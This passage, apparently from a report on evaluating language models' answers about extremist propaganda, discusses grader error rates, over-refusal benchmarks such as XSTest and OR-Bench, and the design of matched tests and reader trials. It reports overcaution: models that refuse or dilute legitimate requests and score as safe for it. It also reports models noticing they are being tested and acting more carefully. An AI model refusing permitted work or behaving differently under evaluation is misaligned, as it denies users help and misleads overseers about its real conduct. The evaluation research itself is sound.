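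The simulation replaces only the last answer, so it can't show whether the new model would drift towards the League over twenty turns of its own. OpenAI also cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Real failures are so rare that a grader with a small error rate can easily flag more false failures than real ones.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 summaries of extremist texts are really propaganda. The grader catches eight of those, but also flags 9% of the others because it mistakes quotation for endorsement, as GPT-4 did with replies to hate in the experiment by Gligorić and colleagues. It would flag 97 summaries, and the developer would report a failure rate of almost 10% instead of 1%. The measure would also reward timidity, because a new model that quoted and explained less would get a better score. People who know the subject need to check a random sample of the grader's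 decisions, including some of the answers it passed.

### When a refusal counts as a pass

OpenAI's main measure in the GPT-5.6 tests is "not_unsafe", which an answer passes if it contains nothing the policy forbids. A refusal therefore passes, as does the hedged summary from which the parent learned nothing. The measure is suited to finding harmful answers, but a reader can't tell from a rising score whether the model has learned to analyse propaganda or to avoid it.

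OpenAI plots the GPT-6 models' safety on harmful requests against their helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that they all improve on earlier models on both measures. It also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores for resisting manipulation may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

Its biology results show why it is useful to report the two rates separately. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Readers can debate whether that was a good trade only because both figures were reported. A similar pair of figures for extremism would be more useful than any of the scores in the table above.

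Researchers have been measuring needless refusals since 2023, when Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe ones. Without the unsafe prompts, a model could get full marks by answering every prompt. Llama 2, a Meta model from that year, refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright.

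XSTest includes a set of prompts about discrimination against made-up groups, which Röttger and colleagues treat as safe because no such people exist. That is reasonable for a one-line question, but not for a request to write the League's next leaflet.

OR-Bench, from 2024, used language models to produce 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, along with 600 toxic ones. The tested models that refused more of the toxic prompts usually also refused more of the harmless ones, so their apparent safety came partly from general caution.

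Both are now mainly of historical interest. They consist of short questions, and a current model is unlikely to refuse one just because it contains the word "kill". The FalseReject test described in the last section is harder. Anthropic also tests harmless requests separately from harmful ones. But short questions don't test how a model responds when a moderator pastes in six pages that praise arson, and counting refusals doesn't detect dilution. OpenAI has started to look for dilution too, and reports that its GPT-6 models are less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats. A test of answers about propaganda should also check what the caveats have replaced.

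### Whether models follow their own specifications

Another approach is to test a model against the rules its developer has published. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for 16 models from six developers, using more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications. For each statement, such as a ban on praising violent extremism, a language model writes prompts that might lead the tested model to break the rule. The tested model answers them, and one of its developer's models judges whether the answers comply.

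*SpecEval* uses the developer's own model as judge because this sets a minimum standard. A developer can't easily dismiss a failure as a misunderstanding of its rules if its own model classified the response as a violation. *SpecEval* found compliance gaps of up to 20% across developers.

Agreement between a model and its judge is weaker evidence than disagreement. If both have learned that any quotation from an extremist text is promotion, the model will refuse to quote the manifesto and the judge will give it a perfect score. The method also can't clarify an unclear rule, such as OpenAI's exception for text that users supply. One judge could pass a translation of the manifesto that another fails. Such disagreements show the developer which sentences of the specification to rewrite.

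### A better evaluation

A better test would use matched requests, like the pairs recommended for training but about documents that the model hasn't seen in training. Each document would come with acceptable requests, such as a summary for a news story, and unacceptable ones, such as a handout for the League's stall. The report on each model should give both error rates. The table shows invented results for three models, each tested on 440 requests of each kind:

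| Model | Acceptable requests refused or diluted | Unacceptable requests fulfilled | Score if only unsafe answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses almost everything | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Agrees to almost everything | 1% | 60% | 70% |
| Usually tells them apart | 6% | 3% | 98.5% |

The last column ranks the most useless model first. (It assumes that all the answers to acceptable requests are safe, which a real test would have to check.)

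A tester needs about 435 independent requests for each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. Four requests of each kind for each of 110 documents gives 440 of each kind, but that would be a minimum because requests about the same manifesto aren't fully independent.

Error rates only count failures, so experts should also rate the analysis. A historian, a moderator and a teacher could score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should agree on what a good answer must contain before reading any. For the manifesto, that might be the true rent figures, the missing evidence on page three, the scolding, the praise for arson, the ban on Velish housing and the appeal for recruits. The hedged summary is safe but contains none of these. The list should vary with the request, because a moderator who asked for a label doesn't want all six. The testers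 should also publish how often the experts disagreed, because a two-point difference between models isn't evidence that one is better if two historians give the same answer very different marks.

The testers could apply the copying test by showing single paragraphs to people who haven't seen the request. These readers would say who they think wrote each paragraph and what the writer wants them to do. If many think the League wrote it, the paragraph has failed, whatever the expert thought of the whole answer. The testers should pick some paragraphs at random and others because they are the worst in each answer, since people choose what to copy. For translations, the readers would only need to notice the label that identifies the text.

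The documents should come from many movements. ADL's extremist category covered some of this range, with statements defending arson against polluters as well as white supremacist slogans. Mirrored manifestos, like those suggested for training, would make a stricter check. Texts from real movements are harder to match, so people with different politics would have to rate each text's severity before anyone compared the models' answers.

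Differences between languages need the same attention. In March 2026, ADL collected 800 replies from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to eight prompts in English and Persian, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. All four rejected antisemitic claims less effectively in Persian. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English replies and none in its Persian ones. Eight prompts are very few, and some, such as one about whether Americans were dying for Israel, concerned a war that was still going on. But the difference appeared in all four models, so it is unlikely to come only from the choice of prompts, and a developer who tests only in English won't see it.

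Testers should run every test on both the model alone and the finished product. OpenAI runs its tests without the additional safeguards that real users encounter. This is the right way to learn about the model, but it doesn't show what a teacher using the product will see.

The requests should also look like real ones, with spelling mistakes and missing context, because models can sometimes detect tests. When OpenAI simulated its internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. A model that detects a propaganda test may take more care with attribution than it would when helping a real reporter. Part of the test should also stay secret, or developers will train on it, perhaps without meaning to.

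### A trial with readers

None of these measures shows how an answer affects its reader. Finding that out takes a randomised trial in which one group reads the assistant's summary of the manifesto, a second reads a hedged summary, a third reads the manifesto itself, and a fourth reads an article on housing that never mentions the League. Most of the inoculation experiments lacked that fourth group.

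Afterwards, participants would say what the League wants, whether the Velish caused the shortage, and how they feel about the Velish. They would also judge true and false statements about housing, because a summary that made them doubt the correct rent figures would have done some harm. The testers should ask again a month later, since effects on belief often fade.

The trial would have to be large, because reading propaganda once probably has a tiny effect on the average person. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, is approximately:

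> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.08, the average in the experiments that Wolfowicz and colleagues reviewed, would take 2,450 people per group, or 9,800 altogether. A trial with 200 people per group would probably not detect harm of that size even if it existed, and a developer might then advertise the result as proof of safety.

Using the Orrin League would avoid exposing thousands of people to propaganda against a real minority. It would also make the trial less realistic, because nobody has grown up disliking the Velish or has a friend in the League. A second, smaller trial could use an old text from a real movement, with an ethics committee's approval and a full explanation to participants afterwards. Neither trial could measure the effect on the rare readers who are already close to violence, because there would be too few of them to noticeably change the average.

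A developer couldn't repeat a trial of this size for every new model. But one trial could include some summaries that had scored well on the cheaper checks and some that had scored badly, and show which checks predict what readers go on to believe. If the single-paragraph check predicted those beliefs and the expert ratings didn't, the developer would know to rely on the single-paragraph check for the next model.
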